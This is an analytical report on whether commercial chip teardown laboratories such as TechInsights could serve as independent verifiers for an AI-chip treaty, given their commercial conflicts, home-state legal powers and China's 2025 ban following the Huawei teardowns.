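TechInsights used to earn most of its money from one-off projects. Under Oakley it moved towards subscriptions, which give customers continuing access to its reports and data. One Oakley page puts recurring revenue at both 65 and 80 percent of the total, presumably because the figures date from different years. Neither figure shows who the subscribers are. In 2017, when project work was still a large part of the business, TechInsights' customers included the world's top ten chip companies, according to Media Mergers. A treaty body should assume that the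 maker of any important AI chip is a customer until TechInsights shows otherwise.

Subscriptions create two problems. First, a large subscriber can decline to renew. It does not need to threaten to do so, because the sales staff will know when its contract ends and what the laboratory is about to report. Second, every new chip makes the library more valuable. Treaty samples could be especially tempting additions because they would include chips that are hard to buy, such as processors that cloud companies design for their own data centres or Chinese accelerators that rarely leave China.

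Treaty work can leak into the library through what an analyst remembers, even if nobody steals an image. Suppose an analyst measures a secret chip for the treaty body and learns that its maker has adopted a new kind of transistor. A month later, the same analyst writes a subscriber report on a phone processor from the same factory. The analyst now knows where to cut and what to look for, and having seen the right number may be enough to improve a cost model.

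In a custom teardown, one customer chooses the chip, pays for the analysis and usually keeps the result. That customer may be the inspected chip's maker or a competitor that would gain from a finding against it. SemiAnalysis's work for its major clients focuses on data-centre chips, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and these are the chips a treaty is most likely to limit. The laboratory could also have a reason to defend its past work. If it told a client last year that a chip had 100 arithmetic blocks and now counts 140 in a treaty sample, it has to admit a mistake or accuse the maker of changing the design.

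In patent support, the laboratory works for one side of a dispute. It may be helping a patent owner sue a chipmaker while inspecting that chipmaker's products for a treaty, and the treaty samples might contain the evidence its client needs. The true client can be hard to identify because a law firm may place the order. Patent work also makes a laboratory look more accurate than it is. Clients can drop a claim after an unhelpful analysis, so the results that reach a court are mostly those that supported somebody's case.

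Investors also have reason to want a teardown firm's information. TechInsights' data informs investment decisions in the chip industry, according to Oakley Capital. In 2022, TechInsights also bought Strategy Analytics, which sells research on consumer technology and is strongest in wireless devices and cars (CVC, 2022). An investor would pay well to know that inspectors had found forbidden chips at a large manufacturer, because the manufacturer could then lose its export licences or customers. Even the name of a sampled chip could move a share price. Analysts who advise investors could hint at what they knew without disclosing any measurements.

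The owners of TechInsights have a financial interest of their own, which could bias its work in either direction. According to DirectorsTalk, strong demand from the AI boom raised the company's value enough to add 13 pence to Oakley Capital Investments' net assets per share in 2025. That was a modest part of the year-end total of 738 pence, but a treaty that slowed the production of AI chips could shrink a market in which TechInsights is doing well. On the other hand, the treaty would bring TechInsights a new customer, and a contractor paid for each sample has a reason to find puzzles that need more samples.

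### Disclosure, barriers and exclusivity

The simplest remedy is to make the laboratory disclose its clients. It could give a small committee of the treaty body the name of every customer that supplied more than, say, 2 percent of its revenue in the past three years, along with anyone who commissioned work on a chip covered by the treaty. Many clients pay for secrecy and would object, so the committee would have to keep the list confidential. Disclosure also doesn't remove a conflict. If all the capable laboratories work for the same chipmakers, the committee will mostly learn that every laboratory it could hire has one.

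Information barriers keep treaty work separate from the rest of the business. The laboratory assigns separate staff, computers and storage, and forbids the treaty team to discuss samples with other colleagues. Banks and law firms use similar barriers, but they are harder to maintain in a small laboratory, where the treaty team may have to share a microscope and only two or three people may know how to prepare a certain kind of die. Barriers also don't remove the financial conflict of interest, because the chief executive is responsible for revenue from both treaty and commercial work.

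Hiding a sample's origin, which laboratories in many fields do to reduce bias, works poorly for chips. The treaty body can hide which factory or shipment a die came from, but probably not whose design it is. A die often carries its maker's markings in the metal, and an experienced analyst would recognise a well-known processor from its floor plan even without them.

The strictest option is exclusivity, under which the firm would stop working for chipmakers and investors during the contract and for a year or two afterwards. The treaty body would have to replace the lost income, which could be most of the firm's revenue. The firm would also lose the steady flow of commercial chips that keeps its staff in practice and its archive up to date, and the staff's skills and the archive are much of the reason to hire it. A ban only on clients whose chips the treaty covers might save little, because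 those clients are likely to be among the largest. The most workable version may be a separate laboratory that a teardown firm staffs and the treaty body pays for in full, with access to the firm's archive and no duty to add to it.

### What the ISO standards require

Two international standards offer ready-made rules. One, ISO/IEC 17025, requires testing laboratories to act impartially, resist commercial and financial pressure, and keep looking for risks to their impartiality, including those from ownership, finances and contracts. They must show how they remove or reduce any risk they find. But the standard doesn't limit how much of a laboratory's income may come from one customer, or forbid work for that customer's rivals. An accredited laboratory can therefore have the inspected chipmaker as its largest client, as long as it has recognised the risk and an assessor accepts its safeguards.

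ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, which judge whether an item meets a requirement. An analyst who measures a transistor is testing, while one who reports that a chip exceeds a treaty limit is doing something closer to inspection. The 2012 edition of the standard sorts inspection bodies by independence:

| Type | Relationship to the items it inspects | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
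| A | Independent of the companies that design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain them | A laboratory with no ties to chipmakers or chip buyers |
| B | A separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation | A chipmaker's internal inspection department |
| C | May belong to a company that makes or uses such items, but has to keep the roles apart | A chipmaker's laboratory that also accepts outside work |

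A treaty body should require Type A status, which would rule out a laboratory if NVIDIA or Huawei bought it and could influence its findings. The requirement is less useful against conflicts involving customers. It bars contractual commitments that could influence the outcome of an inspection, but somebody still has to decide whether a subscription worth 8 percent of a firm's revenue is such a commitment. The treaty body would do better to set its own limit in advance than to argue about it after a disputed finding.

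### Would a firm's reputation keep it honest?

A teardown firm could reply that its business already gives it strong reasons to report honestly. It has many customers, so no single one can dictate a result. Its reports are worthless if people don't believe them, and one faked report could ruin decades of work. Gavin Carter, speaking as TechInsights' chief executive in an interview for Oakley Capital, said that subscriptions let the company serve a broader market. That should make it less dependent on any one client.

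A reverse-engineering firm whose reports have held up for decades is probably careful, because others can check its work. Chipmakers know what is inside their own products and would notice if a report on them were badly wrong. In a patent case, the other side can buy the same chip and hire its own expert. A new government laboratory would have no such record of outside scrutiny.

But reputation disciplines a firm only if others can catch its mistakes, which would be hard under a treaty because samples would be scarce and most findings confidential. If a firm cleared a chip that broke the rules, the inspected state would have no reason to complain, and other parties might never see the die. Reputation would therefore protect the treaty better against false accusations, which the accused state would dispute, than against false clearances.

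A broad client base also protects a firm's independence less when the clients want similar things. If twenty chipmakers each supply 3 percent of a firm's revenue, losing one would matter little, but together they supply 60 percent. A competitor might want the inspected company punished, but most of the chipmakers would still prefer a loose interpretation of a limit on chips. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had many paying clients and reputations to protect, and they still gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

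A planned sale can further weaken the discipline that reputation imposes. An owner who plans to sell next year cares about reputation, because buyers pay for it, but mainly wants to avoid visible trouble before the deal closes, such as an accurate report that leads a government to shut the firm out of its country's market. The owner could prevent such a report without asking anyone to falsify an image, by leaving an ambiguous result unresolved or deciding that the laboratory needs a few more months to be sure.

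## Home states: legal powers and government customers

An owner can delay a report, but the government of the country where the laboratory is located may be able to seize the sample, read the results before the treaty body does, and make it a crime to send those results abroad. That government may also be one of the laboratory's best customers, which can give it influence even if it uses none of these powers.

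### What governments buy

TechInsights markets its services to governments. Its *Empowering Government Agencies with Unparalleled Semiconductor Intelligence* offers support for national security, law enforcement and export control enforcement, and calls the company a "trusted partner of government agencies worldwide". The United States is one of its customers. HigherGov, a website that compiles US procurement records, lists TechInsights as a federal contractor that first registered in 2002 and received an award as recently as September 2025. The company's Colorado subsidiary registered separately in February 2024, according to HigherGov's *Techinsights Usa*. Evidence of Canadian government contracts is harder to find.

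Awards can pay for different things, but many agencies probably just want a subscription. The basic licence in TechInsights' *Terms and Conditions* (2022) for public agencies lets an agency look at an analysis only to decide whether to buy further rights to it. TechInsights keeps the copyright and may resell the analysis to anyone. A government that subscribes on these terms learns roughly what a chipmaker would learn from the same reports, and has little say over which chips the laboratory opens.

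Confidential work ties a company more closely to a government. TechInsights also offers agencies "confidential services for sensitive projects", in which the client could presumably choose the chip, supply it and forbid the company to mention the job. A US Air Force contract with another company, Chiplytics of Seattle, indicates the scale of commissioned work. HigherGov's *47QFLA26C0001* records an award of up to $1,998,396, made without competition, for automated inspection of the microelectronics supply chain. Such work may require security clearances, and an analyst who holds one owes a government legal duties that the treaty body can't waive.

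A treaty body should therefore ask a laboratory how much confidential work it has done for each government, and worry less about subscriptions. The laboratory may be legally unable to answer, in which case the treaty body should assume that it has close ties to the government concerned.

Laboratories in other countries, including Texplained in France, also have state customers. Less is public about the Japanese, Taiwanese and Chinese laboratories, but that doesn't show they are independent of the state. A Chinese laboratory might depend on the state through research grants or orders from state-owned chipmakers without signing a contract with a ministry.

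### Demanding the evidence

China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. With the required documents, intelligence officers may enter restricted premises, question staff, examine or take files and articles, and requisition buildings and equipment. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. A laboratory in Shanghai could therefore have to hand over a treaty sample without telling the treaty body.

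China's National Intelligence Law requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights and not to disclose trade secrets. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the law as largely putting existing practice into writing, so its duty to cooperate is hardly a new burden. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) adds a separate duty to cooperate when security agencies want data, but the agencies must first go through a strict approval process.

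Canada and the United States can also compel a laboratory to help. Canada's intelligence service can ask a Federal Court judge for a warrant, and US agencies can use subpoenas, secret court orders and letters that forbid the recipient to discuss them. A judge outside the agency often has to approve the demand. This is a real protection, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese official, who could not attend a secret hearing or learn that it had happened.

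A government's power to compel a laboratory threatens confidentiality more than accuracy. If a government made a laboratory change a measurement, a second laboratory with a die from the same lot might notice the difference, but it could not detect that somebody had copied the first laboratory's hard drive.

### Stopping a report at the border

Export controls restrict technical knowledge as well as goods. Mondaq's *Canada adopts new export controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors* notes that emails, telephone calls and cloud access can all count as transfers. A laboratory in Ottawa that emailed a report to a treaty body in Geneva might therefore be exporting controlled technology.

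Whether a Canadian firm needed a permit to send a report abroad would depend on the chip and on how much detail the report gave. Since July 2024, Canada has controlled technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, according to WorldECR (2024). The control covers every destination except the United States. A report that a die has 140 arithmetic blocks would hardly help anyone make such transistors, but a process analysis that lists the materials and thickness of each layer might. Permits would therefore be less of an obstacle for a treaty that limits chip performance, because its inspectors could often use the less sensitive kind of report.

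The same Canadian rules control some of the scanning electron microscopes that teardown firms use (Baker McKenzie, *Canada Amends Export Control List to Include Goods and Technology*), so they could delay equipping a new laboratory in a neutral country. In May 2026 Canada also consulted on adding advanced computing chips to its export control list (Omnitrans, *Ottawa launches consultations on proposed amendments to the Export Control List*, 2026). If it adds them, a laboratory in Ottawa might need a permit even to send a spare die to a second laboratory abroad.

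The United States has similar controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to send gate-all-around technology to any country, with exceptions for those that have adopted equivalent controls. Officials apply a presumption of approval for a group of close partners and of denial for countries such as China. They review applications for other countries, including Singapore, case by case.

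If an American laboratory shows this technology to a Chinese citizen, even inside the United States, the US rule treats that as an export to China. The rule makes allowances for people who already worked for the laboratory in September 2024, but not for a newly arrived Chinese treaty inspector. SemiAnalysis might therefore need a licence before a Chinese observer could watch it examine one of these chips in Oregon, even though the presence of such observers could make China much more likely to accept its findings.

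Moving the work to Europe might not avoid export controls. *Amendments to Canada's Export Control List* (Horwitz, FitzGerald and Mesesan, 2024) reports that France and Spain, among other allies, had similar controls in force or in development.

A confidential treaty report would not qualify for the exemption that US export rules generally give to published information, including information on unrestricted sale to the public. TechInsights' agency terms let it end a subscription immediately, without a refund, if it reasonably judges that the client has exposed it to penalties under export-control law. If a treaty body gave Huawei a report so that Huawei could answer an accusation, TechInsights might have grounds to end the subscription, because the United States restricts exports to Huawei.

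China can also stop a report. Its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021). A treaty body is arguably neither judicial nor law-enforcement, but China would decide whether the rule applied unless the treaty settled the point. The law also provides for export controls on data and for national-security reviews whose decisions are final, so the laboratory could not count on an appeal.

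Two Chinese regulations from April 2026 could subject a foreign laboratory to conflicting laws. If a Canadian laboratory withheld a report from a Chinese company to comply with Western export controls, China might decide that the laboratory had enforced an unlawful foreign measure. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) describes a new "Malicious Entity List" for such cases, with penalties that include asset freezes and bans on transactions. The law firm notes that China has used similar earlier powers fairly rarely.

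The other regulation lets officials act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while gathering information about supply chains in China. An inspector who asked a factory where its wafers had gone would be doing something close to this. In the translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, international organisations can also face countermeasures, so the treaty body itself could in principle be a target.

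In Taiwan, the legal risk comes from confidential information a laboratory already holds. A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act set prison terms of up to 12 years for stealing or leaking "national core key technologies" for a foreign power, and the official list includes manufacturing technology for chips of 14 nanometres and below. The offence concerns trade secrets, so an analyst who learned about a process only by cutting open a lawfully obtained chip should be safe. But a failure-analysis laboratory that works for Taiwanese chipmakers may hold their confidential data. If it sent a report on a similar chip abroad, it might have to prove that every finding came from examining the chip.

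### Blocking a sale

A government can also restrict who owns the laboratory. In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS reviews foreign investments, and the president can block a purchase for national-security reasons. In 2017, President Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, the buyer of Imagination Technologies, from acquiring the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. CFIUS pays special attention to companies with "critical technologies", a category that draws on the export-control lists, so it may look more closely at a laboratory that holds controlled chip data.

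The Investment Canada Act lets the Canadian government block a foreign investment, attach conditions to it or order the investor to sell. In 2022 the government made three Chinese companies give up their stakes in Canadian mining firms.

These powers would help the treaty body if an unsuitable buyer tried to buy its contractor. However, each government uses them to protect its own security, and neither would likely let a Chinese investor buy a large stake in a leading teardown firm. The two sides therefore could not easily use joint ownership to make such a firm more acceptable to China.

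### Why reverse engineering is legal

When an analyst photographs a chip's layers, the pictures reproduce the maker's layout, which the law in many countries protects. Both the United States and China make an exception for analysis. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on exclusive rights* (2023), part of the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, lets people copy a layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate its techniques and circuitry. China's revised regulations on chip layouts, the State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), allow copying for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching. They took effect on 15 October 2026, but an English text of the earlier regulations, published by China Daily (2006), contains the exception in almost the same words.

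These exceptions apply only to layout rights. A chip's maker may also have trade secrets, and for those, it matters how the analyst obtained the chip. US law generally permits reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product. China's Supreme People's Court protects people who take apart products bought through public channels.

An inspector's sample may never have been sold publicly. It might come straight off a production line, months before the chip goes on sale, or from a cloud company that doesn't sell its processors. The factory may not own the sample, because contract manufacturers such as TSMC make chips for other companies. A buyer's usual rights don't clearly apply to such a chip, because the U.S. Code gives those rights to the owner of a particular chip, and the Chinese regulations cover chips put on the market by the rights holder or with its permission.

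Member states would need domestic laws that let inspectors take dies and let a laboratory copy and destroy them. Those laws should also keep the results out of a teardown firm's commercial library, because the maker had to give up the chip.

### A Chinese die in Ottawa and an American design in Shanghai

Suppose inspectors take a die from a Chinese factory and send it to TechInsights in Ottawa. They also take an AI processor designed by an American company from a US warehouse, and send it to a commercial laboratory in Shanghai. Without special exemptions, the two samples would need roughly these permissions:

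| Stage | Chinese-made die in Ottawa | US-designed die in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the die | Chinese law that authorises the inspectors | US law that authorises the inspectors |
| Moving it | Chinese export clearance and relief from China's ban on dealing with TechInsights | A US export licence if the chip exceeds the performance thresholds |
| Copying the circuits | None beyond Canada's exception for analysis | None beyond China's exception for analysis |
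| Sending the report | A Canadian permit if it contains controlled technology | Chinese approval if the data laws apply |
| Who could stop the work | China before shipment, Canada afterwards | The United States before shipment, China afterwards |

In both cases, the inspected state can stop the die from leaving the country, and the laboratory's host state can withhold the report. Canada would have little reason to block a finding that a Chinese factory had cheated, but it might be slower to release one that cleared the factory, especially if its allies had already made the accusation in public. China could likewise delay a report that cleared the American company.

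The American company would also worry about sending the sample to Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the United States has restricted China's access to its most powerful chips since October 2022. Sending one to Shanghai would put it within reach of the agencies the restrictions aim to keep it from. If the same model is already on sale in China, legally or otherwise, one more die would reveal little compared with the declared layout. The Shanghai laboratory could therefore identify the chip but probably should not check it against its design.

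Governments can allow chip analysis that their export rules might otherwise restrict. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors could break US export rules, but said it did not intend to act against people who obtained one solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing. A treaty could make a similar exemption legally binding and extend it to samples and reports in every member state. US export rules already exempt some items for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the 2024 rule makes most exemptions unavailable for the chip technology it added to the controls.

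### Would immunity solve the problem?

International organisations usually sign an agreement with the country that hosts them. The United Nations' 1946 convention on privileges and immunities is the standard model. It protects the organisation's premises and archives from searches, exempts goods for its official use from import and export restrictions, and gives experts on its missions immunity for their official acts. A chip laboratory with the same protections could refuse a subpoena and send its reports abroad without a permit.

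A private company can't easily get legal immunity, because immunity laws are mostly written for organisations whose members are states. The US Congress did extend immunities to the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss association. But a legislature might hesitate to do the same for a company owned by private-equity investors, which could use its immunity to block a lawsuit by a customer or an injured employee.

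Protecting only the treaty work would be easier, with the rest of the company left under ordinary law. The treaty body could rent a sealed part of the laboratory as its own premises and own the samples, images and computers there. The analysts could serve as its experts while they worked on treaty samples. The host state would have to promise, in the treaty or a separate agreement, to keep its police and intelligence services out and to let reports leave without a permit.

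This would deal with most of the formal powers, but immunity could not oblige the government to renew its subscriptions or keep commissioning confidential work. Outside work, the analysts would still be subject to the country's laws, as would their families. A Chinese analyst's duty to assist intelligence agencies would continue outside the sealed room unless China agreed to suspend it, and other states would struggle to tell whether it had. The same would be true of a Canadian analyst's obligations under a security clearance.

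The agreement would also bind only Canada, as the host. Even if it promised never to open the sealed room in Ottawa, a Chinese factory that sent a die there would still be dealing with a company on China's unreliable entity list.

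## The Huawei teardowns and China's ban on TechInsights

China put TechInsights on that list in October 2025, six days after the company announced what it had found inside a Huawei AI processor. The processor was the third Huawei chip in just over two years to make international news after a TechInsights teardown. The teardowns and the ban are the closest so far to a real test of whether a rival state will accept a commercial firm's findings. The test was harsh because China had not agreed to any inspection, had no say in choosing the analyst and opposed the American export controls that the findings helped to enforce.

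### A phone chip from SMIC, September 2023

Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, has been under US trade restrictions since 2019. Tighter rules in 2020 stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. Reuters reported that its published specifications mentioned satellite calls but not how powerful the processor was. The phone was on general sale, so getting a sample was easy. TechInsights took one apart in Ottawa in partnership with Bloomberg News, which published the result first.

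TechInsights announced that it had analysed the phone within 24 hours. The processor, the Kirin 9000S, had a die of 107 square millimetres, slightly larger than its predecessor's, and features on the die suggested that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made it. The analysts measured the spacing of the transistors' gates and fins and of the lowest metal wires to work out which generation of manufacturing process SMIC had used. The chip was more advanced than those made with SMIC's 14-nanometre process, but its dimensions were larger than those TechInsights had seen on five-nanometre chips. The analysts concluded that it had seven-nanometre features, which many people had thought SMIC could not make without the newest lithography machines.

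This finding embarrassed the US government. Chinese state media declared the phone a victory in the technology war, according to a headline in TechCentral's *Teardown of Huawei Mate60 Pro shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024) quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, telling CBS News that the export controls were working because the phone's chip was years behind American ones. The United States tightened its chip export rules in October 2023, but it had been preparing the changes before the phone went on sale.

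TechInsights' vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, said in the company's announcement that the discovery might lead to even greater restrictions. The forecast was reasonable, and it was good publicity. A treaty body would have to forbid its contractors from making such comments, because an analyst who discusses how to punish a country will find it hard to look neutral in the next case.

### A TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, October 2024

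The second teardown was of the kind of chip a treaty would limit. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had opened at least one of Huawei's most powerful AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B processor made by TSMC. Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with a report that was not yet public. Nobody has said publicly where TechInsights got the accelerator or whether a client asked for the work.

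*TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (Freifeld, 2024) cites an unnamed source who said that TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing, and that TSMC then alerted the US Commerce Department. A Taiwanese official gave a matching account in AFP's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The official said TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for a customer had ended up with Huawei, then stopped shipments to that customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities.

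The teardown's role in causing the US inquiry into TSMC is less certain. According to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024), the news site The Information had already reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made AI or phone chips for Huawei. TSMC's private alert probably came before that report, so it may have started the inquiry or added to one already under way. The department would not confirm any investigation, and TSMC said it was not aware of being investigated. TrendForce quotes a demand that TSMC and the US export-control bureau give Congress immediate answers about the scale of the "disaster".

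The customer was Sophgo, which had not disclosed that it would resell the dies to Huawei. Bloomberg reported a year later that Huawei had obtained millions of dies this way and that the United States had sanctioned Sophgo.

A laboratory could not have worked out from the die alone how Huawei obtained it. When the news broke, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* suggested that Huawei might be using stock from before the 2020 cut-off, or that the United States had quietly granted a licence. The article ruled out an intermediary slipping Huawei's complex design past TSMC, which is close to what seems to have happened. The die could have fitted any of these explanations, and TSMC's records were needed to show who had ordered it. Treaty inspectors would therefore need access to a factory's order books as well as its chips.

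### The Ascend 910C, October 2025

In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had "received" Huawei's next AI processor, the Ascend 910C, and had released its first analyses to subscribers. It did not say who had supplied the chip. The main findings became public on 3 October, when TechInsights said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The high-bandwidth memory was an older type from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

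TechInsights apparently found Samsung's memory in one 910C and SK Hynix's in another, so a laboratory with only one chip would have missed a supplier. But two samples could not show what share of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies, and Huawei was trying to have more of them made in China. According to Bloomberg, each 910C combines two of the dies used in the 910B. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled about 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough to last through 2025.

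Gülen (2025), in *What did TechInsights find in Huawei's chips to get banned by China?*, notes that SemiAnalysis had also concluded that Huawei relied on TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis had not yet opened its Oregon laboratory and presumably worked from supply-chain research, so its conclusion adds support from a different method rather than from a second teardown.

### Did anyone dispute the measurements?

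Huawei and TSMC both denied the 2024 report, according to ABS News Service's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025). But the replies that Reuters, AFP and Bloomberg published were mostly about who had sold what to whom:

| Teardown | Company | Reply | Did it dispute who made the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Huawei and SMIC | No immediate reply | No |
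| Ascend 910B | Huawei | It had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 US rules took effect | Indirectly |
| Ascend 910B | TSMC | It had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 | No |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | No reply during a week-long holiday | No |
| Ascend 910C | TSMC | The dies appeared to be the same as those in the 2024 teardown, and it had since stopped making them | No, it largely confirmed the finding |
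| Ascend 910C | SK Hynix | It had stopped all dealings with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions | No |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung | It followed US export rules and had no business with the restricted companies | No |

Huawei came closest to challenging the technical result when it told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware. But neither Huawei nor the Chinese government appears to have published a rival teardown, named a different manufacturer or accused TechInsights of using a false sample. TSMC's reply in 2025 is the best evidence that TechInsights was right, because TSMC can recognise its own die and had strong reasons to deny making it.

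The suppliers could accept the finding and still deny wrongdoing, because export rules depend on who knowingly sold a chip to whom. A treaty that banned certain chips outright would weaken this defence and give the manufacturer a stronger reason to dispute the measurements.

### Announcement No. 10

On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce published Announcement No. 10, which added 14 foreign organisations to the unreliable entity list with immediate effect. Most were American defence companies, including several that make drones or weapons against drones. CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), a briefing from a Japanese trade-control organisation, translates the text in full. It contains three bans:

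- The listed organisations may not import from or export to China.
- They may not make new investments in China.
- Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

Earlier listings mostly used the first two bans. CISTEC thinks China added the third with TechInsights in mind. This makes sense because a company that sells information has more to lose from a data ban than a drone maker does. The third ban also covers foreign-owned factories in China.

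The announcement names TechInsights and nine subsidiaries in Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. One is Polish, so a treaty body could not avoid the ban by sending dies to the Warsaw laboratory.

Under the rules behind the list, which CISTEC also translates, officials must consider the harm to China's sovereignty, security and development interests, the harm to Chinese companies, and whether the foreign organisation followed accepted trade rules. They may also weigh other factors, but the rules do not mention whether a report is true. If officials think the facts are clear, they can list an organisation without first investigating it.

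### Why China listed TechInsights

The ministry (MOFCOM) gave one explanation for all 14 organisations. According to its English version, they had variously engaged in military cooperation with Taiwan, made "egregious statements concerning China" and "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". MOFCOM did not say which of these TechInsights had done, and it did not mention Huawei. Fan Wei (2025), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, explained the listings mainly as a response to companies that had supplied Taiwan with weapons and drone technology, an explanation that does not fit TechInsights.

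Much of the press inferred that the Huawei reports led to the ban. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) makes this connection in its headline, while MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) describes the ban as a sign of determination to protect Chinese chipmakers. The timing is consistent with this inference. So is the charge that TechInsights helped foreign governments, since the US sanctioned Sophgo after the 910B teardown.

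The date has another possible explanation. On the same day, China announced new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month. In *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*, Ji and Ma quote the economist Xu Tianchen, who thought China might be trying to gain leverage before the meeting. Both explanations could be true, since China may have wanted a list of foreign targets that week and chosen TechInsights for its work on Huawei.

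The inference is probably right, but it is unconfirmed. Whether it is right matters because China might accept a firm that had done secret work for a foreign government if the firm stopped. A firm that had offended China by reporting accurately on its chips would have to do so again to verify a treaty.

### Is the ban still in force?

The trade truce that Trump and Xi later reached in South Korea, on 30 October 2025, did not lift the ban. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China and United States announced Economic and Trade Relations Deal*, China would suspend or remove countermeasures it had imposed on the United States since 4 March, including its listings of American companies. TechInsights is Canadian, although its American subsidiary is also listed.

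China carried out the promise more narrowly than that wording might suggest. It ended the listings it had announced in March 2025 and suspended the April listings for a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Neither step covered Announcement No. 10. China also agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls it had announced on the same day as the TechInsights ban, so it probably left the ban in place deliberately. The "Notice No. 10" that Morrison Foerster mentions is a tariff adjustment unrelated to TechInsights.

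In November 2026, China extended the suspension of the April listings by another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). It covered 11 American organisations and again left out the October group. Global Trade Alert's database entry, *Inclusion of 22 foreign commercial entities to Unreliable Entity List*, shows no revocation date for TechInsights. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that China has lifted or suspended the ban.

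TechInsights declined to comment when China announced the ban, and it has continued to study Chinese chips, including Huawei's later Kirin 9030. In June 2026, TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) discussed the US Defense Department's expanded list of Chinese military companies and the deadlines defence contractors had to meet. Such work is ordinary business for the company, but it is unlikely to persuade China that TechInsights has stopped helping foreign governments.

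Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* predicted that TechInsights could still take apart Chinese products it obtained outside China. This proved true, so the ban has been a weak obstacle to commercial teardowns. It would hinder treaty verification much more, because inspectors need chips with a documented history, and those have to come from the factory.

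### What the ban would do to a treaty sample

Suppose a treaty body hires TechInsights, the treaty does not mention the list, and inspectors visit an SMIC factory in Shanghai. The list would bar the factory from giving TechInsights a die, since that is a form of cooperation, and would bar TechInsights from importing one from China.

The inspectors could take the die to Geneva themselves and send it on to Ottawa. The treaty body might argue that it was not an organisation in China and that the factory had dealt only with the inspectors. But Chinese officials would decide whether this was a way round the ban, and a factory manager who knew where the die was going would have good reason to withhold it.

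If the die reached Ottawa anyway, it would come without its declared layout, because the factory could not lawfully send the data. TechInsights could still identify the chip but could not check it against the declaration. The factory also could not supply dies for comparison or explain an unfamiliar layer that might have an innocent purpose.

Finally, if TechInsights reported a violation, the accused company could not lawfully send it a rebuttal, a corrected drawing or a second die. China could then reject the finding as unfair, with some justification, even though its own ban had kept the company from responding.

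Better analysis would not remove any of these obstacles. TechInsights' accuracy might even count against it, since its most consequential findings about Huawei appear to have been correct.

Even if the treaty body used TechInsights only for chips from countries other than China, China would probably want a different laboratory to examine them. It would be the main audience for a report that an American company had complied, and it would have to take the word of a firm it accuses of working for the other side.

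The ban also gives other laboratories with Chinese customers reason to worry about the consequences of reporting on Huawei, even if nobody in Beijing ever contacts them. The United States could put similar pressure on a Chinese laboratory by adding it to the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. This could cut off supplies and repairs for the laboratory's microscopes.

### Could a treaty waive it?

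The episode can also be read as encouraging for chip verification, which needs evidence as strong as the 910B teardown provided. The teardown led a manufacturer to stop shipments and alert two governments within days, and the manufacturer later more or less confirmed the identification. China's response may suggest that the research was credible, since governments rarely punish research that nobody believes.

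However, the evidence persuaded TSMC, Taiwan and the United States, which had reasons to act on it. Nobody presented it to China in a process that China had joined. TechInsights reportedly warned TSMC before publishing, but there is no public sign that it gave Huawei the same chance to respond. A treaty body could warn both sides, let Chinese observers watch the work and keep a second die from the same lot for a Chinese laboratory. China might object much less to the same measurements under those conditions, although nobody has tried this approach.

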